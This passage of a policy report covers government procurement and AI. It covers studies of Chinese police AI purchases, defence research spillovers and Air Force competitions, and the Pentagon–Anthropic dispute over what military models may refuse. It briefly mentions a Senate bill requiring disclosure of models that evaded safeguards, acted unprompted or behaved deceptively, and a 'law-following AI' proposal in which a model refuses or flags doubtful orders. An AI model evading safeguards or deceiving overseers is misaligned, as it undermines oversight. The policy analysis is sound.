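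Sorting the software was another possible source of error. A program used each product's description to classify it as government or commercial, and it was right only about 72% of the time. If it had often misclassified police software as commercial, the commercial increase might not have been real. But it was very accurate at recognising government software, and stricter sorting gave similar results.

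The study shows that a government contract can change how much a firm sells to other customers. It provides much less evidence about how the products behave, because it counts each one equally, whether it tracks shoppers or unlocks an office door.

### Protests, police purchases and exports

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined why the police were buying by combining procurement and software records with reports of unrest. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*, the data covered 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

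Police bought more facial-recognition AI after local unrest. Something else could explain both, such as city growth, if fast-growing cities had more protests and bigger police budgets. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but should not otherwise affect what the police buy. Unrest predicted from the weather was also followed by more purchases. Weather that usually encourages protest had a smaller effect on unrest where the police had already bought more of this AI, which suggests the technology helped suppress unrest.

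Contracts do not record political motive, so the researchers inferred it from timing and called a police contract "politically motivated" if the area had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years after its first such contract, a firm had produced about ten (48.6%) more software products, including commercial ones. To check whether local conditions explained the increase, the researchers compared police contracts with contracts from other public bodies in the same places, and the police contracts led to more new software.

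These firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. The researchers found no sign that firms without contracts lost out. This was a form of spillover, since software firms that had grown by serving the police were selling more widely, including abroad. But the study does not show whether the exported products were better suited to surveillance than they would otherwise have been.

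### Defence research and private research

In the United States and many of its allies, defence is a major part of government research spending. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) tested whether this money replaces companies' own research or encourages more of it. They used 23 years of data on 26 industries in OECD countries (mostly rich democracies), and data on French firms from 1980 to 2015.

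Governments may fund industries that are about to grow anyway, so the researchers also predicted each industry's defence funding from changes in the national defence research budget and the industry's usual share of it. When the budget rises after an attack or a change of government, aerospace gets much more money and textiles get hardly any more, whatever the prospects of either industry.

"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to spend 5% to 6% more of their own money on research. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries when government funding increased. In American aerospace, the paper estimated that $3.03 billion of defence research in 2002 led to another $1.95 billion of private research, or about 64 cents per dollar.

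This estimate is causal if national defence budgets affect an industry's research only through the funding. The attacks of September 2001 complicate this because they raised defence spending and also reduced demand for airliners. Comparing the same industry across countries in the same year removes the effects such a shock had worldwide, but not any extra effect on American firms.

### When the buyer specifies the product

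What the government asks for may matter as much as how much it pays. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied two kinds of US Air Force research competition for small firms. In a conventional competition, the Air Force specified what it wanted, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. In an open one, firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

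Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the budget determined how many won. Firms just above and just below the cutoff should be very similar, so a later difference between them is probably due to the award. The main sample had 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award.

Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of getting a later Pentagon contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, a patent by 8.9 points, and venture capital by about 12 points. Conventional awards were three times as large, at about $150,000 each, but had no positive effect on any of these. They may have made firms more likely to win further awards from the same programme, but that evidence is weaker.

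Open competitions attracted younger firms, so the difference could be due to which firms applied. The researchers checked this with 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition before trying an open one. Winning an open award still raised these firms' chance of a later Pentagon contract by about 15 percentage points. Winning one of the most narrowly specified conventional competitions reduced a firm's patenting. One of the researchers worked for the Air Force, which had an interest in showing that its reform worked, but the cutoff design makes it unlikely that this affected the result.

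German data suggest a similar pattern. *Public Procurement, the Nature of Innovation, and Growth* (Arrieta Vidal and Zavala, 2026) found that firms with more exposure to public contracts were slightly less likely to launch products new to the market, and earned slightly more from existing ones. This association may not be causal, since firms with established products may be better at winning public contracts.

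### Computer vision and surveillance patents

For *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues examined more than 19,000 research papers and 23,000 patents (summarised in Nature Asia, 2025). In a random sample, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about people. Lead researcher Abeba Birhane said the team had found "pervasive and normalised surveillance" rather than harm confined to a small part of the field (quoted in LatestLY, *5-fold surge in research linked to surveillance-enabling patents, study finds*, 2025).

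This study looks more closely at what the technology does than the Chinese studies do, but it measures an association between research and later patents, not the effect of government demand. Showing that effect would require comparing, for instance, laboratories that gained military funding with similar ones that did not. Shops, carmakers and phone companies also want software that recognises people. In addition, a patent does not show that anyone built the product or sold it to a government.

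### Comparing developers with and without contracts

Researchers could also use the first Chinese study's method to study refusals. Suppose they ask commercial models from two groups of developers the same legitimate military questions, before some of the developers sign defence contracts and again a year later. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Refused before | Refused a year later | Change |
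|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that signed contracts | 30% | 18% | −12 points |
| Developers that did not | 26% | 20% | −6 points |

The other developers' models also refused less, perhaps because the whole industry was fixing needless refusals, so the contracts may not explain the contractors' whole 12-point fall. If the contractors would have followed the same trend without contracts, their rate would have fallen by 6 points to 24%. The contracts would then explain the remaining 6 points, from 24% to 18%. The groups can start at different levels because the calculation compares only the changes.

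An earlier round of tests would help check whether the two groups shared a trend. Suppose that in the year before the contracts, the contractors' refusal rate had already fallen from 34% to 30% while the other group's had stayed at 26%. If the gap would have kept shrinking by 4 points a year without the contracts, the contracts explain only 2 points.

The estimate can also be too low. The other developers' rate fell by 6 points. If 3 of those points came from developers loosening their models in the hope of a contract, or out of fear after Anthropic's exclusion, the shared trend would be only 3 points and the contracts' true effect would be 9 points, not 6. If government pressure had changed every developer's models equally, this method would find no effect.

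There are also very few frontier developers, whereas the first Chinese study had 919 firms. With four contractors and two other developers, there are 15 ways to choose four companies out of six, so even a result in which the contractors had the four largest falls would happen by chance one time in 15. Asking each model thousands more questions would not solve this, because it would not add any developers.

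Researchers could get a larger sample by including every company that sells AI to the US government. According to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (2026), 87% of these vendors hold only one or two contracts, while firms such as Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton dominate by total value. But many vendors build on other companies' models, so such a study would mostly measure changes in the software around a model.

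### Studies of language models so far

No published study appears to estimate how government contracts changed a language-model developer's products. Recent work on government buying covers other firms. For example, *Defence innovation and procurement reform* (Kapstein, Ospital and Wolff, 2026) evaluates the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies.

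Researchers have begun to collect the kind of data such a study would need. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tracks refusals over time on more than 400 social issues. In tests on OpenAI and DeepSeek models, it could detect policy changes the companies had not announced. If military questions were added, the system could supply before-and-after figures for comparing developers.

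Researchers have to collect the earlier figures before developers withdraw old models. During the 13 months of *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of bias in how models judge business pitches, providers retired two of the models, removed a third and changed a fourth without changing its name. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok's political behaviour had changed between releases, but Grok 3 is no longer available for further tests. The study notes that outsiders cannot tell whether xAI intended the change.

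Other recent statistical work concerns state media, which can influence a model's answers without any contract. In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026), researchers questioned AI systems in the national languages of 16 countries. The systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of traffic. A broader comparison in the same study found no significant excess. Any influence from state media probably affects the models of contractors and other developers alike, so comparing the two groups would miss most of it.

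### How far the results carry over

The results that depend on money probably carry over least. Applicants to the Air Force competitions had about 20 employees on average, so a $50,000 award could pay for a noticeable part of their work. Anthropic's Pentagon award could have supplied at most about 1.8% of the company's revenue in the quarter when the award began.

The estimate from defence research is also unreliable at this scale. If OpenAI's Pentagon funding had grown a hundredfold, from the initial $2 million to the $200 million ceiling, and all of it had counted as research money, the estimate applied mechanically would predict an elevenfold rise in OpenAI's own research spending, which is absurd. The estimate comes from industries in which defence money was already important, so it is a poor guide to a company with mostly commercial revenue.

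The Chinese result depends on data that firms could reuse. OpenAI's promise not to train its commercial models on the Pentagon's data would prevent such reuse, but the company could still learn from doing the work. Beraja and colleagues also found signs of this kind of learning, since firms with data-rich contracts made more software for storing and managing data. But adjusting for firms' potential to benefit from such learning barely changed the main result, so it may matter less to OpenAI's commercial models than reusing the data would.

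The closest American parallel is the nuclear classifier that Anthropic built for Claude using indicators from the National Nuclear Security Administration. Like the police video, the indicators were government information that a firm could reuse in a commercial product.

The Air Force result may apply better to AI models because it concerns how a government words its request. The general aims of the July 2025 agreements, such as improving "military utility", are almost as broad as those of an open competition. A demand for "minimal refusal rates" is closer to those made in a conventional competition, and its effects might be limited to a government version of the model. The analogy is loose because refusal rates and patents are different kinds of outcome.

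Large companies may also care more about later contracts than about the first one. *The Private Value of Innovating for the Government* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) linked the value of government research contracts to later production contracts, but only for firms that were large or did their own production, and only when the government awarded the research contract without competition. If developers expect much bigger orders to follow, a small first award could influence them more than its size suggests.

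All these studies measure what firms did after a government paid them, not how they responded to threats. The export controls of June 2026 led Anthropic to add a new classifier to Fable 5 within three weeks. Researchers who compared developers by their contracts would miss that change or attribute it to something else.

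## Who should decide what a government's model refuses

Whether a government has the right to change a model is a separate question from whether it has done so. Officials, developers and legislators each claim some authority over what a military model may refuse, and some critics think companies should have no part in the decision.

### Elected authority and the "private veto"

The Pentagon believes that people accountable to voters should set the rules for war. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, objects to letting one company control the military's rules and policies (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda, agrees. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, O'Neill (2026) argued that "operational control can't rest with a private permission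 structure". Her colleague Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

This argument is much stronger once the military depends on a model. Before that, a developer's limit is only a contract term, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else, as Anthropic accepted. Switching later is slow, and until the military can switch, the limit is close to a veto. Vincent reported that in September 2026 officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. But in late October, eight months after the ban, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

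Officials are accountable only for decisions that people outside their department can see, so voters cannot punish an official for a targeting rule they have never heard of. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to Hegseth in July that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about its new AI contracts, except that they allowed "lawful operational use" on classified systems.

Congress is also an elected authority, but it has not decided most of the disputed questions. Thayer (2026) wrote in *In Claude We Trust?* that a debate about the government's legal power to conduct mass surveillance is "better had in Congress" than in a contract dispute. That is a reasonable objection to Anthropic's method, but until Congress settles the question, an "any lawful use" clause leaves the decision to the Pentagon.

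The Pentagon also says it does not want to do what Anthropic refused to allow. According to Fox News, officials say that humans stay involved in lethal decisions and that the military does not conduct domestic surveillance. Newswav quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying the department has "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. If these statements are true, a written limit would restrict the department little in practice. The department's best reply is that someone must still decide borderline cases, and that a supplier should not be the one to do it.

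### A developer's right to decline

In a statement quoted by Built In, Anthropic defended its limit on autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability, and its limit on surveillance as a matter of "fundamental rights". Anthropic has expertise on reliability because it has tested the model more than anyone else, but it has no special expertise on rights. A general who overrules the company on reliability is therefore ignoring technical advice, whereas overruling it on rights is only a political disagreement.

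Many of Anthropic's supporters defended its right to refuse without defending the limits themselves. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four technology trade associations argued that a disagreement over commercial terms is not a supply chain risk, and that the government may have violated the First Amendment by compelling Anthropic to alter "its expressive product". The associations, whose members sell to the government, warned that technology companies might decide government work was not worth the risk. According to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026), a bipartisan group of 17 former officials told the D.C. Circuit in October that its ruling for the Pentagon would "threaten all defense contractors".

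Nobody elected Anthropic, which is the obvious problem with letting it decide. If it may refuse surveillance work on principle, another developer may refuse to help enforce immigration law or gun law, and the public cannot vote either company out. Companies can also drop their own limits without public debate, as Google did with its pledge on weapons. Thayer adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has little moral authority because he keeps building a technology that he thinks might destroy humanity. That criticism may be fair, but it doesn't affect whether a model can reliably choose targets.

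A company doesn't need a public mandate to refuse to take part in something, though it would need one to forbid it to everyone. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer tightened its distribution to keep its products out of executions, which are lawful in many American states. This made executions harder to carry out, but it didn't overrule any legislature, and states looked for other suppliers and methods. An AI developer can defend its refusals in the same way as long as the government has alternatives. The defence is weaker if the developer's model is already part of the systems that commanders use every day.

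### Leaving it to legislatures

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a former CIA analyst, blames Congress for the lack of rules. "We have really no guidelines for you all, really no law," she told Pentagon nominees at a hearing, adding that this was "on us, on a bipartisan basis". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* that Congress should put limits in the annual defence law. In her July letter, Warren asked for the contracts partly to "inform Congress's legislative duties", but did not propose a statute. She argued that any standard allowing all lawful use makes abuse possible.

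A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used, and would stay in force if a developer's management changed. Legislators would also have to defend it in public. But Congress is slow, and it often writes vague rules or leaves the details to the department it is trying to limit. It could also authorise the uses that Anthropic refuses. Anyone who says legislatures should decide but would reject that result is arguing for particular limits rather than for legislative authority.

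Opinion polls don't show a clear public mandate for any institution. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, 62% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. The three-point gap is too small to justify favouring the companies over the government.

Public opposition to one of the disputed uses is clearer. In late 2020 the polling company Ipsos asked nearly 19,000 adults in 28 countries about the use in war of weapons that could select and attack targets "without human intervention". About 61% were opposed and 21% in favour. A campaign against such weapons commissioned the poll, and the question did not mention military advantages or what an enemy might do. Both polls predate the Anthropic dispute, and neither included a question about whether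 a supplier should be able to refuse a lawful military use.

### Warfare as a duty of the state

Like the Pentagon, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to companies setting limits on military models. She told Biddle that private corporations were gaining the power to make "determinations in warfare that are ultimately state obligations". She meant a model's targeting recommendations as well as its guardrails, so her criticism applies to the Pentagon for buying such recommendations as much as to Anthropic for restricting them.

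Under the laws of war, a state must distinguish civilians from fighters and take precautions before an attack, and it cannot hand that responsibility to a software company. If a model recommends bombing a school and an officer approves the strike, the state is responsible regardless of the contract's liability terms.

A developer cannot supply a model without deciding how it responds to an ambiguous order, how much doubt it expresses and which mistakes to correct first in training. Removing every guardrail is also a decision about warfare. A state could avoid depending on a developer's choices by training its own model, which few could afford, or by taking a model's weights and doing the final training itself.

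Khlaaf's argument is more convincing as a demand that governments learn to set and check requirements themselves. Aircraft makers design aeroplanes, but public authorities set the safety standards and decide whether an aeroplane may fly. Congress has gone further on missile defence. According to Tech Policy Press, an earlier defence act made one missile defence function "inherently governmental", so that only federal employees or the armed forces can perform it, after fears that contractors offering missile defence by subscription could shut it off. The act did not extend the rule to subscription software for surveillance and targeting.

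### When "lawful" does not settle the question

All these positions would be closer if everyone agreed on what the law allows. People disagree partly because legislators wrote many of the rules when the activities they govern were too expensive to do on a large scale.

If an analyst needs an hour to work out one person's habits from location data that an agency has bought, doing this for a million people would take 500 working years, so no agency would try. A model might do it in a day. The law on buying data has not changed, but the analysis it permits used to be rare and can now come close to mass surveillance. Justice Samuel Alito made a similar point in a 2012 Supreme Court case about tracking a car, writing that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were practical ones. When Parnell calls mass surveillance illegal and Warren warns that "all lawful use" permits it, both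 can therefore be sincere, because they are probably describing different activities.

Autonomous weapons raise a different problem, because the main American restriction is a Pentagon policy, not a law. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a Congressional Research Service analyst who explains that this does not require manual control. A person can assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon, which may then operate autonomously. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the directive's review process for an urgent military need, though the Pentagon must now tell Congress within 30 days. On 5 June 2026, five weeks after the Pentagon announced its latest agreements with suppliers, Trump ordered it to update the directive within 90 days.

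Courts can approve a government programme that is later ruled unlawful. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls, with repeated approval from judges on a secret court. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute the government relied on had never authorised the programme. A developer bound by an "all lawful uses" clause in 2010 would have had no good contractual reason to refuse to analyse those records.

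This means that "we only do what is lawful" can be true while the public still has no say in what happens, but it does not make the developer's judgment better than the government's.

### Models that refuse illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and other legal scholars proposed designing AI agents to refuse to break a core set of laws, whoever gives the order. They use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that serves its user loyally but ignores the law. Governments are a particular worry because an official who wants to do something illegal has needed other people to help, and some of them refuse. With enough obedient AI agents, the official would need fewer people.

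The proposal avoids some of the objections to private limits, because the public's representatives wrote the laws the model would follow. It also resembles the existing rule for American service members, who must obey lawful orders and may generally assume that an order is lawful, though that assumption does not protect them if they carry out a plainly criminal one.

A model usually has much less information than a soldier. Suppose an analyst uploads purchased phone location data and asks which phones were at a demonstration in Chicago and where their owners live. The analyst may have a court order, be running a training exercise with invented names, or be breaking the law. The files could look the same in each case. If the model asks for legal authority, the analyst can type in a case number that the model cannot check. If it refuses unless it can verify that authority, it will block lawful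 and possibly urgent work. The analyst could also split the job, asking one copy of the model to match phones to home addresses and another to list the phones at the demonstration. Neither request looks especially suspicious alone.

A more workable design would vary the model's response with how clear the law is. The model could refuse orders that would be criminal on any plausible facts, such as killing soldiers who have surrendered. When a request's legality is doubtful, it could do the work but send a record of the request to a lawyer or inspector outside the analyst's chain of command. This would not stop every illegal act in time. It would need an office with the staff to read the records and the power to act on them, and a developer cannot provide those by training a model.

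Somebody would also have to tell the model what the law means. If the executive branch decided, a model built in 2010 would have treated the phone records programme as lawful. If the developer decided, a private company would again have a veto, though a less visible one, and under the D.C. Circuit's ruling a trained refusal could help justify excluding the supplier. A short list of obvious crimes would avoid most of these disputes, but it would not cover the use people disagree about most, which is the use of legally purchased data.

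### Publishing the contracts

Warren gave Hegseth until 20 July to supply the full terms agreed with eight companies (her count includes Oracle) for classified networks, including any changes proposed during negotiations. She asked whether the terms were identical, and whether any company had received narrower language that the Pentagon had not offered Anthropic. Axios reported that Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has also called for more transparency about these deals.

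Publishing the contract terms would take little effort and quickly settle several arguments, including over whether OpenAI's signed contract mentions "minimal refusal rates". The Pentagon has good reasons to hide which missions a model supports, but publishing a general ban on domestic surveillance would not reveal them. OpenAI published parts of its own agreement without any obvious harm.

Congress may prefer private reporting. In October 2026 senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill covering companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, these companies would have to tell the Pentagon who can access a model's weights and describe past cases in which the model evaded safeguards or acted without being told to. They would have to report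 security incidents, including theft of weights, within 72 hours and worrying behaviour within seven days, and confirm every 90 days that their information was still accurate. The text of S. 4656, published by the U.S. Congress, covers similar topics, including "deceptive behavior".

These reports would help the Pentagon much more than the public. They also focus on security and dangerous behaviour, so it is unclear whether a developer would have to report that it had reduced refusals because the Pentagon asked. Whether OpenAI's 2025 agreement met the threshold could also depend on whether officials counted its ceiling or the far smaller sum they first committed.

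### Limits in statute

Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March 2026, and other proposals followed in June. Gillibrand's went furthest on nuclear weapons, because it would prohibit using AI to target them as well as to launch them (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require a clear chain of command for AI-assisted lethal strikes and limit domestic mass surveillance (Office of Senator Schiff, *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails*, 2026).

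The Senate Armed Services Committee then added limits to its draft of the annual defence law, the National Defense Authorization Act. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the text largely followed a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

| Proposal | Lethal force | Surveillance | Nuclear weapons |
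|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin's bill | Human judgment and supervision required | No spying on people in the US without a legal reason | No launch or detonation by AI |
| Gillibrand's bill | No offensive fully autonomous weapons | No mass domestic surveillance | No targeting or launch by AI |
| Senate committee draft | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" required | No monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting of individuals in the US | No AI decision to launch or detonate |

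*Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (Office of Senator Slotkin, 2026) describes a ban on autonomous weapons killing "without human authorization". But the bill, as quoted by Responsible Statecraft, prohibits killing "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". That wording is close to the Pentagon's existing policy and may not require a person to approve each strike. The bill's limit on surveillance exempts spying that has a legal reason, so it may add little where buying data is already legal. González, a critic also quoted by Responsible Statecraft, called it misleading to suggest that the proposed legislation would "prohibit" the military's use of AI.

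The Senate draft was more detailed. It would require autonomous systems to let people intervene or take manual control, and to keep records of how they selected targets. It would also create a database of failures and near misses. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft would ban using the technology to monitor or track individuals in the United States, though Liang found its protections against surveillance less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. The committee still wanted the military to use AI, and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

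The House draft left more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping the use of force. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, saw both drafts as attempts to limit the Pentagon's power over policy. Members of Congress have also pressed the department by letter. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* reports that Democratic lawmakers were concerned that the department had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, which may have led to faulty operations.

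The House passed its version of the defence authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 on 22 July. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise between the House version and the committee's own draft, and both chambers still have to vote on it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot programme on data security for AI systems. The summer drafts are evidence of what lawmakers were willing to propose, but not of what will become law.

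The main limits in these proposals restrict the Pentagon, so none of them specifies what a developer's model must refuse. But they could change the argument about refusals. If Congress bans AI from launching nuclear weapons, a developer that trains its model to refuse such an order is helping the military obey the law, so it is hard to call the refusal a private veto.

The Senate draft looks fairly ambitious beside the European Union's AI Act, because it would put limits on the military itself into law. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, largely because national security remains the responsibility of member states. European legislators did set detailed limits where they had clear authority, including on the police. Police may use live facial recognition in public only for listed purposes, such as finding a kidnapped person,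 and normally need approval from a judge or independent authority first. If an army lent its surveillance system to the police, the Act would apply to that use.

### Testing the government's version

Independent testing would show how the government's model behaves, which contracts cannot. Last year's defence act took a step towards this by requiring the Pentagon to create a standard way of assessing its AI models. The framework is due in June 2027, and the first assessments of major systems are due by January 2028. Developers release new models many times a year, so the Pentagon may have replaced many of today's models before anyone assesses them under the framework.

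The mandatory assessment covers systems with at least 500 Pentagon users a year, except those used only for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might have very few users. The assessment would apply to a popular tool for drafting emails but not to a targeting model used by 200 analysts.

Independence is a harder problem than timing, because the Pentagon would be assessing its own systems. The Senate draft would give a role to the Pentagon's operational testing office, which is more independent of the people buying the technology, but the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Security-cleared testers from another department would be better placed to report an unwelcome result. They could publish refusal rates, since an enemy would learn little from knowing that a model refuses 98% of requests to help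 kill prisoners.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require thorough checks before the Pentagon awards a contract. It has also proposed a "five-second rule" that would give people a minimum time to consider an AI weapon's decision. Such a rule would be easier to test than a requirement for "appropriate" judgment. But it would be unworkable for some defences against incoming missiles, and a five-second wait would not necessarily stop an exhausted operator from approving a bad target.

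### Recusal and the revolving door

An official should not negotiate with one developer while owning shares in its competitor, even if existing rules allow it. A ban on such holdings would be simple to follow and would remove an obvious reason for suspicion. Publishing recusals would let outsiders check whether officials had stepped aside when they should have.

Rules for people who leave government are harder to write. A waiting period before former officials can advise a developer's engineers would close a gap in the lobbying rules, but it could also keep out people who know how models fail in the field and would push for better safeguards. A shorter ban, limited to work on contracts with the official's former department, seems more sensible. Neither rule would do much to limit influence that comes from shared beliefs.

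It would also help if the Pentagon disclosed how it chooses suppliers. Warren asked for the criteria behind its agreement with Reflection, a company that had not yet released any AI model. Staff also need a safe way to report problems that disclosure rules miss. One of the Senate bills MeriTalk compared would protect personnel who report misuse of AI, safety concerns or violations of civil liberties, and would create anonymous reporting channels.

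### Keeping government and commercial models apart

A separate government version protects the public from changes that only the military wants. If Anthropic trains Claude Gov to discuss weapons more freely, that change doesn't affect people with ordinary accounts. The Pentagon has begun deploying frontier models tuned for military use, so some separation already exists.

The disadvantage of a separate version for government is that outside researchers cannot test it on a classified network. Without independent testing, the most permissive models would be the ones that the fewest people can check.

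Completely separating the government and commercial versions would also block useful changes. The public benefited when government testers found ways around commercial safeguards and the developers fixed the flaws. Developers should keep special permissions inside the government version but share security fixes with everyone, unless a fix would reveal something secret.

### Several suppliers

Trump's June memorandum also ordered the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to speed up buying advanced models from several suppliers. Having several suppliers is the most direct answer to the fear that a private company could veto government decisions. If a commander can move a task to another model the same afternoon, one developer's refusal only briefly delays the work. Having alternatives also weakens the case for punishing a developer that refuses, since the government can get what it needs from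 another supplier.

However, more suppliers can mean fewer limits. Warren cited a press report that Pentagon officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to accept "any lawful use". If every supplier has to accept the same clause, the Pentagon's wider choice of models gives the public no additional protection. Toh and Mullins trace the Pentagon's dependence to a shift towards private weapons and technology suppliers that began decades ago, and buying from eight companies instead of one does not reverse that shift.

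Competition would do less damage to safeguards if some limits were not negotiable. A law that banned a few uses for every supplier would stop the Pentagon from playing developers off against each other on those uses, but the Pentagon could still choose the model that works best. Developers could still refuse other work, though they would lose the contract to a rival if the Pentagon thought the refusal unreasonable.
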